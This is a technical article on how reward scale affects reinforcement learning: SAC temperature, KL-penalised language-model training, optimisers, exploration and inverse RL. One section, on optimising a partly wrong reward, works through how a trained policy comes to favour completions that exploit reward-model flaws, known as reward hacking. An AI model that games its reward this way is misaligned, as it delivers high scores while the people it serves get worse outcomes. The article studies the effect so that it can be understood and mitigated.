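In the best-known experiment on reward scale, Haarnoja and colleagues (2018) varied the scale while training SAC on Ant-v1, a simulated four-legged robot with eight action dimensions. With small rewards, the policy became nearly uniform and performed much worse. With large rewards, the robot learned quickly at first, but the policy then became nearly deterministic and settled into a poor solution because it explored too little.

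Only the failure at small scales came from a change in the best policy. At those scales, the objective gave the reward so little weight that near-random behaviour was close to optimal. At large scales, the optimal policy is closer to the one with the highest return, so the poor result came from the learning process. The best scales were 5 for Ant and three other robots, and 10 and 20 for two versions of a humanoid. Because the algorithm's temperature was fixed at 1, these scales are equivalent to temperatures of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 on the original rewards.

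That fairly narrow range was specific to the benchmarks. Later that year, *Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Haarnoja, Ha and colleagues, 2018) repeated the sweep on three of the benchmark robots and on a simulation of Minitaur, a small four-legged robot. The benchmark robots all performed well at scales between about 1 and 10, but Minitaur needed a scale roughly 100 times larger.

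The unit of length may explain much of the difference. On the physical Minitaur, the main part of the reward was the distance in metres moved since the last control step. The robot learned to walk at 0.32 metres per second with 50 control steps per second, so it earned about 0.006 per step before penalties. Measuring in centimetres would have multiplied that part of the reward by 100 without changing what the robot was supposed to do.

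The same paper shows that a policy's randomness can change during training even when the reward scale is fixed. On a simulated running task with a constant temperature, the policy's entropy fell slowly as the Q values grew. This was one reason for adjusting the temperature automatically to meet an entropy target, an approach covered under rescaling below.

*Deconstructing Actor-Critic* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) varied the temperature instead of the reward scale, which has an equivalent effect on the optimal policy. It reports over 33,000 experiments on a one-step task built from water treatment data, in which the agent tunes a pump controller. The experiments tested SAC at several temperatures with four kinds of action distribution. Results with the squashed Gaussian, which SAC normally uses, varied most between runs. The ratio of reward to temperature determines the best policy, but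 a given implementation may not reach that policy reliably, even in a one-step task.

### The KL penalty

With a KL penalty, the best policy is the reference policy reweighted by the exponential of the reward:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. The proof in *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) takes one line of algebra. For any policy π and a given prompt,

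E[r] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The term β log Z does not depend on π. The remaining KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π = π*, so π* is the unique optimum.

Multiplying the reward by c changes the exponent to cr/β, which has the same effect as dividing β by c. In *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) derive the corresponding equations for tasks with many steps, where V is β log E[exp(Q/β)] and the expectation is over actions from the reference policy. The substitution used for the soft Bellman equations also works here, so the best policy depends only on the ratio of reward to β.

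Reward scale has an exponential effect on the odds of individual completions. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on training image generators, gives the odds between any two outputs as their odds under the reference model times exp((r₁ − r₂)/β). With β = 0.1, scoring 1 point higher multiplies an output's odds over the other by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Doubling the reward squares that factor to about 485 million.

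An entropy bonus differs from a KL penalty towards a uniform policy with the same weight α only by a constant α log k per step, where k is the number of available actions, because KL(π ‖ uniform) = log k − H(π). This constant shifts the reward, so it matters only if episodes can differ in length.

The choice of reference matters a great deal for language models, since choosing tokens uniformly produces gibberish. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) compared a KL penalty with an entropy bonus on Pythia models. With a well-tuned KL penalty, divergence from the reference model grew early in training and then rose slowly, although the result was sensitive to β. Training with an entropy bonus was fragile across model sizes. The amount of divergence a model could use also depended on its size, so a reward-to-β ratio that suits one model may not suit another.

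#### How far the policy moves

If the rewards of the reference model's completions follow a normal distribution, the KL divergence at the optimum has a simple formula. Let the distribution for a given prompt have mean μ and variance σ². Its density is proportional to exp(−(r − μ)²/(2σ²)). Multiplying by exp(cr/β) and completing the square gives another normal density with the same variance and a mean of

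μ + cσ²/β

The KL divergence between two normal distributions with variance σ² is the squared distance between their means, divided by 2σ². Since the reweighting depends only on r, this is also the divergence between the two policies:

KL(π* ‖ π_ref) = (cσ²/β)² / (2σ²) = c²σ²/(2β²)

Doubling the scale doubles the gain in mean reward, measured in the original units, but quadruples the divergence. With σ = 1 and β = 0.5, the reward gain and the divergence are both 2, and doubling the scale raises them to 4 and 8.

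The spread σ usually differs between prompts, so under a single reward scale the optimal policy drifts further on some prompts than on others. If σ is three times as large on one prompt as on another, the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy will be nine times as large there, given the same c and β.

The normal approximation breaks down for large c/β. The study of text-scoring models described earlier used standardised rewards with β as low as 0.01. For σ = 1 and β = 0.02, the formula predicts an optimum 50 standard deviations above the mean, with a divergence of 1,250, but actual scores don't go nearly that high. For any reward distribution, the rate at which the divergence grows with λ = c/β is λ times the variance of the reward under the optimal policy for that λ. As the policy concentrates on the highest-scoring completions, that variance falls towards zero and the divergence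 levels off. If a single completion scores highest and has probability p under the reference model, the divergence never exceeds log(1/p). When β is this small, the learning rate and the number of training steps probably limit the drift more than the penalty does.

Updating the reference model also changes the effective reward scale. If each round of training reaches its optimum and the resulting policy becomes the reference for the next round, then after K rounds the policy is proportional to π_ref exp(Kr/β), as if the reward had been multiplied by K. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) warns that repeated updates accumulate this way unless something anchors the policy to the initial reference, and that as the policy becomes more concentrated, it is more likely to exploit reward errors.

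### Optimising a reward that is partly wrong

Learned rewards contain errors, and the reward scale determines how strongly those errors affect the trained policy. If the reward model scores a worse completion above a better one by δ, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the worse one over the better one by exp(cδ/β).

In a small example, the reference model produces three kinds of completion. Ordinary ones make up 89.9% and have a learned and true reward of 0. Good ones make up 10% and have a learned and true reward of 2. The remaining 0.1% exploit a flaw in the reward model, with a learned reward of 3 and a true reward of −2. With β = 1, the optimal policy at each scale is:

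| Scale c | Good completions | Exploits | Mean learned reward | Mean true reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (reference model) | 10% | 0.1% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 1 | 45% | 1.2% | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 81% | 6.0% | 1.79 | 1.50 | 1.68 |
| 4 | 65% | 35% | 2.35 | 0.59 | 3.26 |
| 8 | 3% | 97% | 2.97 | −1.87 | 6.62 |

Both rewards are in their original units. The learned reward rises at every step, while the true reward peaks near c = 2 and then collapses, a pattern called over-optimisation or reward hacking. Exploits were too rare in the reference model's output to matter, and a test of the reward model on 1,000 sampled completions would have included about one exploit.

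*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) works through a continuous example. The reference distribution is uniform between 0 and 1, the learned reward of an outcome x is x, and the true reward is a different function of x. The paper plots expected true reward against KL divergence to locate a "hacking threshold", beyond which further optimisation lowers it.

True reward does not always fall. Suppose the learned reward is the true reward plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed under the reference model. If the true reward accounts for a share ρ of the variance, a share ρ of every gain is real, at any scale. Reducing the scale is still worthwhile, because drift has a cost. With total variance σ², the true gain minus the KL penalty is

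ρcσ²/β − c²σ²/(2β)

which is highest at c = ρ. If half the variance is error, the best choice is to halve the reward. At c = 1 the two terms cancel, so the trained policy is no better than the reference model once the penalty is subtracted. At c = 2 it is worse. This calculation assumes that β is the right price for drift in units of true reward. It also relies on errors that are no worse among high-scoring completions than elsewhere, which is the assumption that the three-completion example breaks.

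Experiments usually vary β and hold the reward fixed. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) trained four Pythia and Qwen models of 1 to 3 billion parameters on learned rewards and used a stronger "gold" model to judge the results. For two of the models, it tried β values of 0, 0.001, 0.005, 0.01, 0.1 and 0.2. For the optimal policy, the nonzero values are equivalent to a 200-fold range of reward scales. The final values for the four models ranged from 0.005 to 0.1.

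The paper also retuned β whenever it changed the number of epochs used to train the reward model. This is sensible because a reward model's scores can keep growing with further training, as in the earlier example of an expert who never errs. If two reward models were compared at the same β, a difference in scale could be mistaken for a difference in quality.

The gold model in such experiments is only a stand-in for human judgement. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) tested coefficients of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, using a gold model based on Llama-3.1-8B that matched 75.2% of the preference labels in its validation data. The gold model's scores can reveal when a policy exploits flaws specific to the smaller reward model, but not when it exploits a flaw that both models share.

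### Adding a learned reward to other rewards or costs

When the objective is a sum of rewards, their relative scale determines how much of one the agent will trade for another, even without an entropy bonus or a KL penalty.

The careful and hurried annotators from the previous section provide an example. Both groups prefer completion A to completion B, but the fitted reward gap is smaller for the hurried group. Now add a safety classifier that charges A 1.5 more than B:

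| Source of the learned reward | A's lead in reward | A's extra safety cost | A's net lead | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful annotators | 2.20 | 1.5 | 0.70 | A |
| Hurried annotators | 1.00 | 1.5 | −0.50 | B |

Even if the two groups agree completely about how much better A is, the safety trade-off changes because one group gave noisier answers. In IRL, assuming the wrong temperature has the same effect. If α̂ is ten times too high, the learned reward is ten times too large relative to the cost, and the agent accepts ten times as much cost for the same benefit. Training at α̂ does not correct this, because the cost was not inferred together with the reward.

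Adding learned rewards together raises a similar problem. Suppose one driver chooses to overtake 90% of the time, and another driver in the same situation chooses to wait 73% of the time. If we learn both rewards with α = 1, their sum favours overtaking by 2.20 − 1.00 = 1.20, whether the first driver has a stronger preference or is only more consistent.

A formula in Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, shows what a weighted sum does under a KL penalty. Let π₁ and π₂ be the best policies for two separate rewards with the same reference and β. Leaving out the paper's extra penalty term, the best policy for the sum w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ is proportional to

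π_ref × (π₁/π_ref)^w₁ × (π₂/π_ref)^w₂

Multiplying r₁ by 3 has the same effect as multiplying w₁ by 3. Giving two rewards a weight of 1 each therefore does not give them equal influence if their sizes are very different.

When rewards are added together, the influence of each depends on its spread as well as its weight. *Decomposer*, a 2026 paper on turning symbolic music into programs, notes that high-variance components can dominate when an algorithm normalises rewards only after adding them. For example, if two independent rewards have standard deviations of 3 and 1, the first supplies 90% of the variance of their sum.

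Changing the weights doesn't always change behaviour in proportion. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on mathematics problems with two binary rewards, one for a correct answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens. They kept the weight on correctness at 1 and lowered the weight on length from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. They tested both GRPO, which scores each response relative to others for the same prompt, and their own method, GDPO, which normalises each reward separately.

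On AIME, a competition-level test, weights of 0.75 and 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers by at most 1.3 percentage points under either method. Only a weight of 0.25 produced a clear increase. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the length reward being much easier to obtain, as the model reached nearly the full amount within about 100 steps. A threshold effect is also expected whenever an agent chooses between a few distinct options. In the annotator example, the extra safety cost can vary between 1.00 and 2.20 without changing either group's best choice.

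Giving the length reward only for correct answers worked better than changing its weight. Under GDPO, this change raised accuracy on AIME from 53.1% to 57.7%, though the share of overlong answers also rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. Lowering the reward's weight then steadily increased that share. The trade-off between two rewards is easier to control when the agent cannot earn the easier one by sacrificing the more important one.

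Liang and colleagues argue that reward weights are an unreliable way to control trade-offs, because rewards differ in scale, distribution and calibration. Their method, PRISM, trains the model to follow a separate policy for each reward, plus one that represents bad behaviour, and combines their outputs when generating text. On science questions it beat the strongest alternative by 17.8 points with one 1.5-billion-parameter model, but by only 0.6 points with a 3-billion-parameter model. Because PRISM changes several parts of training at once, these gains don't show how much harm mismatched scales cause. PRISM still needs weights to combine the policies, although users can adjust them without retraining.

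Maximising the learned reward subject to a limit on expected safety cost removes the exchange rate between the two from the objective. The best policy is then the same for every positive scale factor c, because c multiplies the whole objective and does not affect the limit. Someone still has to choose the limit, but they can state it in the cost's own units, such as collisions per million kilometres, without knowing the scale of the learned reward. However, Liang and colleagues describe constrained methods as often unstable in training and hard to optimise.

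## Where scale changes only how learning goes

For an agent that maximises only expected return, the reward scale c does not affect which policy is best. But training moves towards that policy through many small updates, and c affects both the size of those updates and the data the agent collects along the way.

### Gradients and losses

Policy-gradient algorithms make an action more likely if it turned out better than expected. Hessel, van Hasselt and colleagues (2019), in *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard update for an actor-critic algorithm, which trains a policy and a value estimate together. With a learning rate η, it is

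Δθ = η (G − V(s)) ∇ log π(a | s)

where θ stands for the policy's parameters, G is the return that followed the action, and V(s) is the estimated value of the state. The difference G − V(s) is the advantage. If the value estimate keeps pace with the reward, multiplying the reward by c multiplies the advantage, and hence the update, by c. The policy therefore changes exactly as it would at the original scale with a learning rate of cη.

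Too high a learning rate can almost end exploration after one success. Suppose an agent with a softmax policy chooses A or B with equal probability and has a value estimate of zero and a learning rate of 0.1. It picks A and receives a reward of 1. The update raises A's score by 0.05 and lowers B's by 0.05, so the agent now picks A 52% of the time. If the reward is multiplied by c = 100, the same update makes A's score 10 higher than B's. The agent then tries B about once in 22,000 choices, even if B's reward is twice as large.

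The value estimate V is usually trained by minimising the squared error (G − V)², which grows by a factor of c² when the reward is multiplied by c. If the estimates are stored in a table, each update moves an entry by a fixed fraction of its error. When the entries start at zero, each one is therefore exactly c times what it would have been at the original scale, so the table needs no new learning rate.

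When the reward is multiplied by c, no single learning rate makes a neural network reproduce its original training run. Suppose the output weights are also c times larger and the hidden layers are unchanged, so that the network's estimates match the scaled reward. The error is then c times larger, and so is the gradient for the output weights. Their updates should also be c times larger, so the output layer can keep its original learning rate. But the error reaches the hidden layers through the larger output weights, so the hidden layers' gradient is c² times larger, and their learning rate would have to be divided by c².

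Hessel and colleagues tested a tabular actor-critic agent on a chain of nine states, with 20 runs of 5,000 steps for each setting. Performance fell rapidly when the reward scale was much smaller or larger than 1. They report that retuning the learning rate for each scale can fix this in a problem this small, but not in larger ones. In larger problems the right learning rate may also change during training. *Return-based Scaling* shows that the size of the value loss can differ by ten orders of magnitude between Atari games, and can rise or fall substantially within one run.

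### What Adam cancels

Many deep reinforcement learning programs use Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each parameter separately. Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, keep a moving average m of each parameter's gradient and a moving average v of its square. Leaving out a correction for the first few steps, the update is

Δθ = η m / (√v + κ)

The small constant κ, usually written ε, prevents division by zero and defaults to 10⁻⁸. Multiplying the gradient by c multiplies both m and √v by c, so c cancels if κ is zero. *Unit Scaling* (2023) states that c must also stay constant throughout training.

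Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by c gives a step of η m / (√v + κ/c), so shrinking the reward has the same effect as raising κ. For a parameter with a steady gradient of 10⁻⁶, Adam takes 99% of the full step. Multiplying the reward by 0.001 reduces this to 9%.

A change of scale during training disrupts Adam's step sizes because the moving averages still contain gradients in the old units. Suppose the reward suddenly becomes ten times larger and the gradient is otherwise constant. With the default settings, m adapts within a few dozen updates but v takes thousands, so the steps grow to about five times their normal size before shrinking back. If the reward becomes ten times smaller, the steps shrink to about a tenth of normal and are still below half 3,000 updates later. This can happen whenever someone trains a policy on a reward model that is still being trained.

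Even perfect cancellation would help the policy more than the value network. The policy's best parameters do not depend on c, but the value network's outputs must scale with c, and Adam limits each parameter's step to roughly η. An output bias that moves by 0.001 per update needs 1,000 updates to reach 1 and 100,000 to reach 100. A real network gets there sooner because its weights also change, but larger targets still take longer.

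*Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization* proposes that reward scaling helped PPO so much on simulated locomotion because the advantages consist mostly of raw rewards until the value estimates catch up. The distribution of advantages became smoother after scaling, most noticeably on the three tasks that gained most. Scaling by a constant worked as well as dividing by the standard deviation of cumulative returns, so the benefit did not depend on running statistics.

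Hessel and colleagues found that optimisers such as Adam gave some protection against changes of scale, but less than PopArt did. PopArt, a method from *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016), normalises the value targets.

### Clipping, penalties and shared networks

Gradient clipping shrinks any gradient whose norm exceeds a limit. With a limit of 0.5, a gradient of norm 0.1 passes unchanged. Scaling the reward by c = 100 raises that norm to 10, and clipping then divides the gradient by 20. This prevents very large steps, but once every batch exceeds the limit, a batch with an unusually large gradient moves the parameters no further than an ordinary one. Adam cannot restore the difference, because it receives the gradients after clipping.

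With the Huber loss, a common replacement for squared error in Q-learning, the reward scale c can change the value estimates themselves. The loss is quadratic for errors up to a threshold, often 1, and linear beyond it. Suppose the threshold is 1 and an action gives a reward of 1 with probability 10% and 0 otherwise. At c = 1, all errors fall in the quadratic part, and the best estimate is the mean, 0.1. At c = 100, the rewards are 100 and 0, and the estimate that minimises the loss is 0.11, or 0.0011 in the original units. The agent would now prefer a guaranteed reward of 0.05, although the gamble is worth twice as much on average and the best policy has not changed.

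Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, causes problems when rewards are small. *Remember and Forget for Experience Replay* (2018) points out that in DDPG, a deterministic-policy algorithm, this penalty can be negligible or can dominate the value error, depending on the size of the rewards. If rewards are multiplied by c, a two-layer network's output can be scaled to match by multiplying each layer's weights by √c. This multiplies the penalty by c, while the squared error is multiplied by c². At c = 0.01, the error term falls by a factor of 10,000 but the penalty by only 100, so the penalty pulls the value estimates towards zero.

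Policies and value estimates often share hidden layers, which are updated using the sum of the policy and value gradients. Suppose the two gradients are equal in size when the reward scale c is 1. At c = 10, the policy gradient is 10 times larger. The value gradient is also 10 times larger at first, but can become 100 times larger as the output weights grow, making up 91% of the total. Many PPO implementations normalise the advantages in each batch, which removes c from the policy gradient but not from the value gradient, so the value gradient's share can reach 99%. Adam rescales the sum without changing these proportions. At a small reward scale the imbalance reverses, and the shared layers learn little about value.

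Settings such as the learning rate and the entropy coefficient still need tuning when the value targets are normalised. *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) used an automated search to set both, along with the optimiser's small constant and, in its Atari experiments, the gradient-norm limit.

### Exploration

An agent also has to try actions that currently look worse, and some methods for deciding when to try them depend on the reward scale.

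An ε-greedy agent chooses a random action with probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimated value. Only the order of the estimates matters, so scaling them all by c does not affect how it chooses actions. DDPG explores by adding random noise to its actions, and the size of that noise does not depend on the reward either.

An agent that explores with softmax chooses actions with probability proportional to exp(Q/α), so for a fixed temperature α it becomes greedier as the reward scale grows. Here α controls only how the agent gathers data. If the objective includes an entropy bonus, the reward scale also changes the best policy, as described in the previous section.

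Other agents always take the action with the highest estimate but start with estimates that are deliberately too high. When a reward is lower than the estimate, the estimate falls, which leads the agent to try other actions. Suppose action A gives a reward of 1, action B gives 2, both estimates start at 6, and each update moves an estimate halfway to the reward. The agent tries A three times before settling on B. At c = 10 the rewards are 10 and 20, so the starting estimate of 6 is too low. If the agent tries A first, its estimate for A rises to 8, and it never tries B.

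Count-based methods add a bonus for actions that the agent has rarely tried. Suppose the bonus is 1/√N after N tries. At reward scale c = 1, the agent has tried A 100 times and estimates its value at 1, and has tried B once and estimates its value at 0.5. Adding the bonuses gives 1.1 for A and 1.5 for B, so it tries B again. At c = 10 the value estimates are ten times larger but the bonuses are the same, so the totals are 10.1 and 6, and it stays with A.

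The table compares the four methods on these examples, using the same estimates of 1 and 0.5 for the ε-greedy and softmax agents.

| Method | c = 0.1 | c = 1 | c = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε-greedy with ε = 0.1: chance of trying B | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Softmax with α = 1: chance of trying B | 49% | 38% | 0.7% |
| Initial estimates of 6: tries of A before abandoning it | 6 | 3 | Never abandons it |
| Count bonus: further tries of B if its estimate stays the same | 44 | 2 | 0 |

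Curiosity bonuses, which reward the agent for observations it predicts badly, have the same weakness as count bonuses if their size is fixed. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem with payments that agents make to each other for cooperating. In its prisoner's dilemma example, a fixed payment has to be at least 1 to sustain cooperation, and multiplying all the payoffs by 10 raises that minimum to 10.

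An initial value estimate of exactly zero is equally optimistic at every scale, because rescaling the rewards never changes their sign. A neural network's initial outputs, however, are close to zero but not exactly zero. *Return-based Scaling* puts the typical noise in a new value network's outputs at about 0.01. If the rewards are around 0.001, that noise determines which action looks best at the start of training, so even an ε-greedy agent may begin by collecting different data than it would with larger rewards.

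### Experiments with DDPG and deep Q-networks

DDPG is a useful test because it has no entropy bonus and its exploration noise does not depend on the reward. Early users commonly multiplied rewards by 0.1 to stabilise training. *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (2017) found no improvement from rescaling on simulated running and hopping tasks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, published a month later, found large but inconsistent effects, using five runs per setting. Adding layer normalisation, which standardises the activations inside a network, changed which reward scales worked. The paper takes this as a sign that the effects come from deep networks and gradient-based training. Either excessive weight decay or the small constant in the Adam optimiser could explain the failure to learn at factors below 0.01, but the experiment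 did not separate them.

In *On the Importance of Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning-based Dynamic Algorithm Configuration*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2025) trained a double deep Q-network to control a genetic algorithm, which searched for a hidden string of n bits by mutating and recombining candidates. At each step, the agent chose how many candidates to generate, and its reward was the number of additional correct bits minus the number of candidates evaluated. A larger n allowed larger populations and therefore much larger penalties, so the researchers also tried dividing the reward by n. For any given n, this multiplies every reward by the same constant, c = 1/n.

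They ran each setting ten times for 500,000 steps and compared the results with a policy derived from theory. Nguyen, Le and colleagues added PPO to the comparison in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (December 2025). The table gives the average running time of the best policy found, divided by n (lower is better).

| Policy | n = 50 | n = 100 | n = 200 | n = 300 |
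|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double deep Q-network, original reward | 5.43 | 6.44 | 7.05 | 8.62 |
| Double deep Q-network, reward divided by n | 5.11 | 5.84 | 6.82 | 6.17 |
| PPO, original reward | 5.53 | 6.67 | 7.81 | 8.53 |
| PPO, reward divided by n | 5.53 | 6.40 | 7.41 | 8.04 |
| Theory-derived policy with the same choices | 5.48 | 5.93 | 6.24 | 6.30 |

Scaling the reward improved the best policies from each set of Q-network runs at every size, but many of those policies appeared early in training and then disappeared. With n = 100, 29% of the policies saved during training with the scaled reward came close to the theory-derived policy, compared with 5% with the original reward. In the last quarter of training, the share with the scaled reward was only 9%. With n = 200 and n = 300, no saved policy came close under either reward.

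Nguyen and colleagues attribute the remaining failures to insufficient exploration. With the original reward, the Q-network's policy hardly changed between evaluations, and the agent settled on the smallest population in every state. Raising ε from 0.2 to as much as 0.5 did not fix this. Adding a constant to the reward, which changes how optimistic the initial estimates are, worked much better. Choosing c therefore solved part of the problem, probably by making the values easier to learn, but could not make the agent explore enough. PPO gained little from dividing by n and nothing noticeable from dividing by the standard deviation of cumulative rewards, whereas its gains on locomotion were large.

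### Reward-scale tests of learned update rules

Luo (*Self-Discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, September 2026) tested how well several algorithms tolerate a change of reward scale. They included A2C, a standard actor-critic algorithm, and Disco103, an update rule that researchers found by machine search instead of designing by hand. Disco103 carries a memory from one update to the next, which could let it adapt to the size of the rewards.

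Luo ran A2C 12 times at each of three reward scales on Catch, a simple game of moving a paddle under a falling ball. Scores were normalised so that random play is 0 and perfect play is 1. A2C scored 0.99 with the original rewards, 0.002 with rewards 1,000 times larger and 0.008 with rewards 1,000 times smaller. Adding PopArt raised the score at the large scale to 0.996 but left the score at the small scale near zero.

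The failures at the small and large scales probably have different causes. A2C had an entropy coefficient of 0.01, and shrinking the rewards by a factor of 1,000 is equivalent to raising that coefficient to 10. Near-random play may then be close to optimal for the training objective, and normalising the value targets cannot change that. At the large scale, the entropy bonus is negligible and PopArt fixed the failure, so the likely cause is the size of the value errors.

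Luo also tested five reward scales, from 0.01 to 100, on two games from MinAtar, a set of miniature Atari games. The table gives the reward rate as a percentage of the same algorithm's rate at scale 1, after removing the scale factor. Each figure comes from eight runs.

| Game and algorithm | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, A2C | 77% | 102% | 100% | 98% | 92% |
| Breakout, Disco103 | 101% | 101% | 100% | 105% | 102% |
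| Freeway, A2C | 0.3% | 0.6% | 100% | Above 80% | 70% |
| Freeway, Disco103 | 17% | 15% | 100% | 116% | 146% |

Luo counted a scale as usable if the algorithm kept at least 80% of its normal rate. By that standard, A2C could use four of the five scales on Breakout and two on Freeway, while Disco103 could use all five on Breakout and three on Freeway. Disco103's Freeway results varied greatly between runs. At scale 0.01, for example, the 95% interval runs from 0.4% to 81%. A2C's low scores at small scales may again come partly from the entropy bonus. But with the same settings, A2C tolerated a 1,000-fold range of scales on Breakout and only a 10-fold range on Freeway, so a scale that works on one task may fail on another.

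In a more controlled test on Catch, Disco103's memory helped it cope with small rewards. With its memory intact, it scored at least 0.8 at all seven scales from 0.001 to 1,000. When Luo reset the memory to zero after every update, it reached 0.8 only at scales of 1 and above, and its score at 0.001 fell from 0.83 to 0.004. A memory from the wrong scale also lowered scores. Agents trained on rewards of scale 0.001 scored 0.02 with a fixed memory copied from an agent trained at scale 1,000, but 0.53 if the copied memory could adapt. On MinAtar Breakout, however, Disco103 still coped with all five scales without its memory.

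### Rewards that barely separate the likely outputs

Learning can also be slow because the policy's usual outputs all earn nearly the same reward. For a softmax policy with one adjustable score per output, the gradient of the expected reward J with respect to the score of output y is

π(y) (r(y) − J)

This is close to zero if y is rare or if its reward is close to the average. If every output meets one of these conditions, the objective is nearly flat.

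Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved a general version of this for language models. Their measure is the variance of the reward over the completions that the current policy produces for a prompt, averaged over the training prompts. They analysed training with very small steps and showed that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

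(average reward variance)^(−1/3)

The result holds no matter how accurately the reward model ranks completions. The constant of proportionality depends on factors including the KL coefficient, the maximum completion length and the network.

Part of this effect comes from scale. Multiplying rewards by c multiplies their variance by c², so the minimum time is multiplied by c^(−2/3). With c = 0.001, the minimum time is 100 times longer. Without a KL penalty, plain gradient descent actually slows by a factor of 1,000, because every gradient is 1,000 times smaller. A learning rate 1,000 times higher removes this slowdown completely.

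Learning also depends on which outputs the reward separates, and multiplying the reward by a constant can't change that. Suppose a policy produces completions X and Y about half the time each and almost never produces Z. One reward model scores them 0, 1 and 2, and another scores them 0, 0.01 and 2. Both give the same ranking and cover the same range, but the reward variance under this policy, ignoring Z, is about 0.25 for the first model and 0.000025 for the second. Multiplying the second model's scores by 100 restores the gap between X and Y, but it also raises Z's score to 200, so Z would cause a very large update if it ever appeared. Any noise in the scores of X and Y is also multiplied by 100.

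Razin and colleagues first normalised all the rewards to a common scale, so their experiments measure separation. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with five learned reward models, using a stronger reward model as the ground truth. They also trained on the ground truth itself and on a version of it that ranked every pair of outputs correctly but compressed the differences between them. The compressed version had a variance of only 0.11, compared with 0.31 to 0.63 for the learned models, and training on it raised the ground-truth reward much more slowly than training on less accurate models did.

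After one pass through the data, reward variance correlated at 0.98 with the gain in the reward used for training and at 0.83 with the gain in the ground-truth reward. These figures come from only a few reward functions, so their exact size means little. For the first couple of passes, training on some learned models worked better than training directly on the ground truth. With longer training, the ground-truth reward levelled off sooner under the learned models and could fall as the policy exploited their errors.

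A reward model needs to be accurate as well as have high variance. In a second set of experiments with public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest gains in its own score, but it was inaccurate, and the ground-truth reward did not rise correspondingly. The best reward model also differed between language models, because variance depends on what each policy tends to produce. A frozen reward that trained one policy well may therefore train a new policy slowly, even at a carefully chosen scale.

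### Effects by component

The table assumes that the other settings stay fixed while the reward scale changes.

| Algorithm component | Effect of a larger scale | Effect of a smaller scale |
|---|---|---|
| Policy update, plain gradient descent | Larger steps, which can end exploration early | Smaller steps and slow learning |
| Value network, plain gradient descent | Gradients grow by c to c², with a risk of instability | Hidden layers learn slowly |
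| Adam, policy parameters | Almost none while the scale is constant | Almost none until gradients approach the small constant κ, then smaller steps |
| Adam, value network | More updates needed to reach the larger values | Values are quick to reach, but initial noise can swamp them |
| Gradient clipping | Active more often, so unusual batches count for less | Rarely active |
| Huber loss | Estimates move from the mean towards the median | Behaves like squared error |
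| Weight decay on the value network | Negligible | Pulls estimates towards zero |
| Shared policy and value layers | Value loss dominates | Policy loss dominates |
| ε-greedy exploration | None, if the estimates scale with the reward | None, if the estimates scale with the reward |
| Softmax exploration | Greedier choices | More random choices |
| Positive initial value estimates, positive rewards | Less optimistic, and eventually pessimistic | More optimistic, with longer exploration |
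| Count or curiosity bonus of fixed size | Too small to matter | Dominates the reward |
| Reward variance under the current policy | Grows by c², but relative gaps between outputs stay the same | Shrinks by c², which flattens the objective |

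## Setting the scale while the reward is being learned

An IRL algorithm that returns a single reward has to choose one scale, even when many scales fit the data equally well. It also has to exclude the reward that is zero everywhere, because every policy is optimal under it. Few papers describe this step as choosing a scale. The code may set the scale through a bound, a penalty, a norm, a prior or a temperature of 1, and anyone who reuses the reward also gets that scale.

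### Bounds, norms and margins

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, looked for the reward that best separates the expert's policy from other policies. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) describes the method as an optimisation with two aims, a wide gap between the expert's action and the next best one, and small rewards. In symbols, the algorithm maximises

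Σ_s [Q(s, expert's action) − Q(s, next best action)] − λ Σ_s |R(s)|

subject to a limit on the size of the rewards, which lecture slides from Brown University (2024) call Rmax.

Both terms of the objective double when every reward doubles. If any reward function makes the objective positive, scaling it up increases the objective further, so the solution grows until some state's reward reaches the limit, Rmax. If λ is so large that no reward function makes the objective positive, the solution is zero everywhere. Rmax therefore sets the scale, while λ controls how many states have a nonzero reward. A known range is convenient for whoever trains the next policy, but because Rmax determines the size of the largest reward, that size doesn't show whether the expert was avoiding a pothole or a pedestrian.

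In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) write the reward as a weighted sum of features, w · φ(s), with each feature between 0 and 1. Their algorithm finds the weights under which the expert beats all the policies found so far by the widest margin, trains a new policy on those weights, and repeats. Doubling the weights would double the margin, so they limit the length of w to 1, and the best w has length 1.

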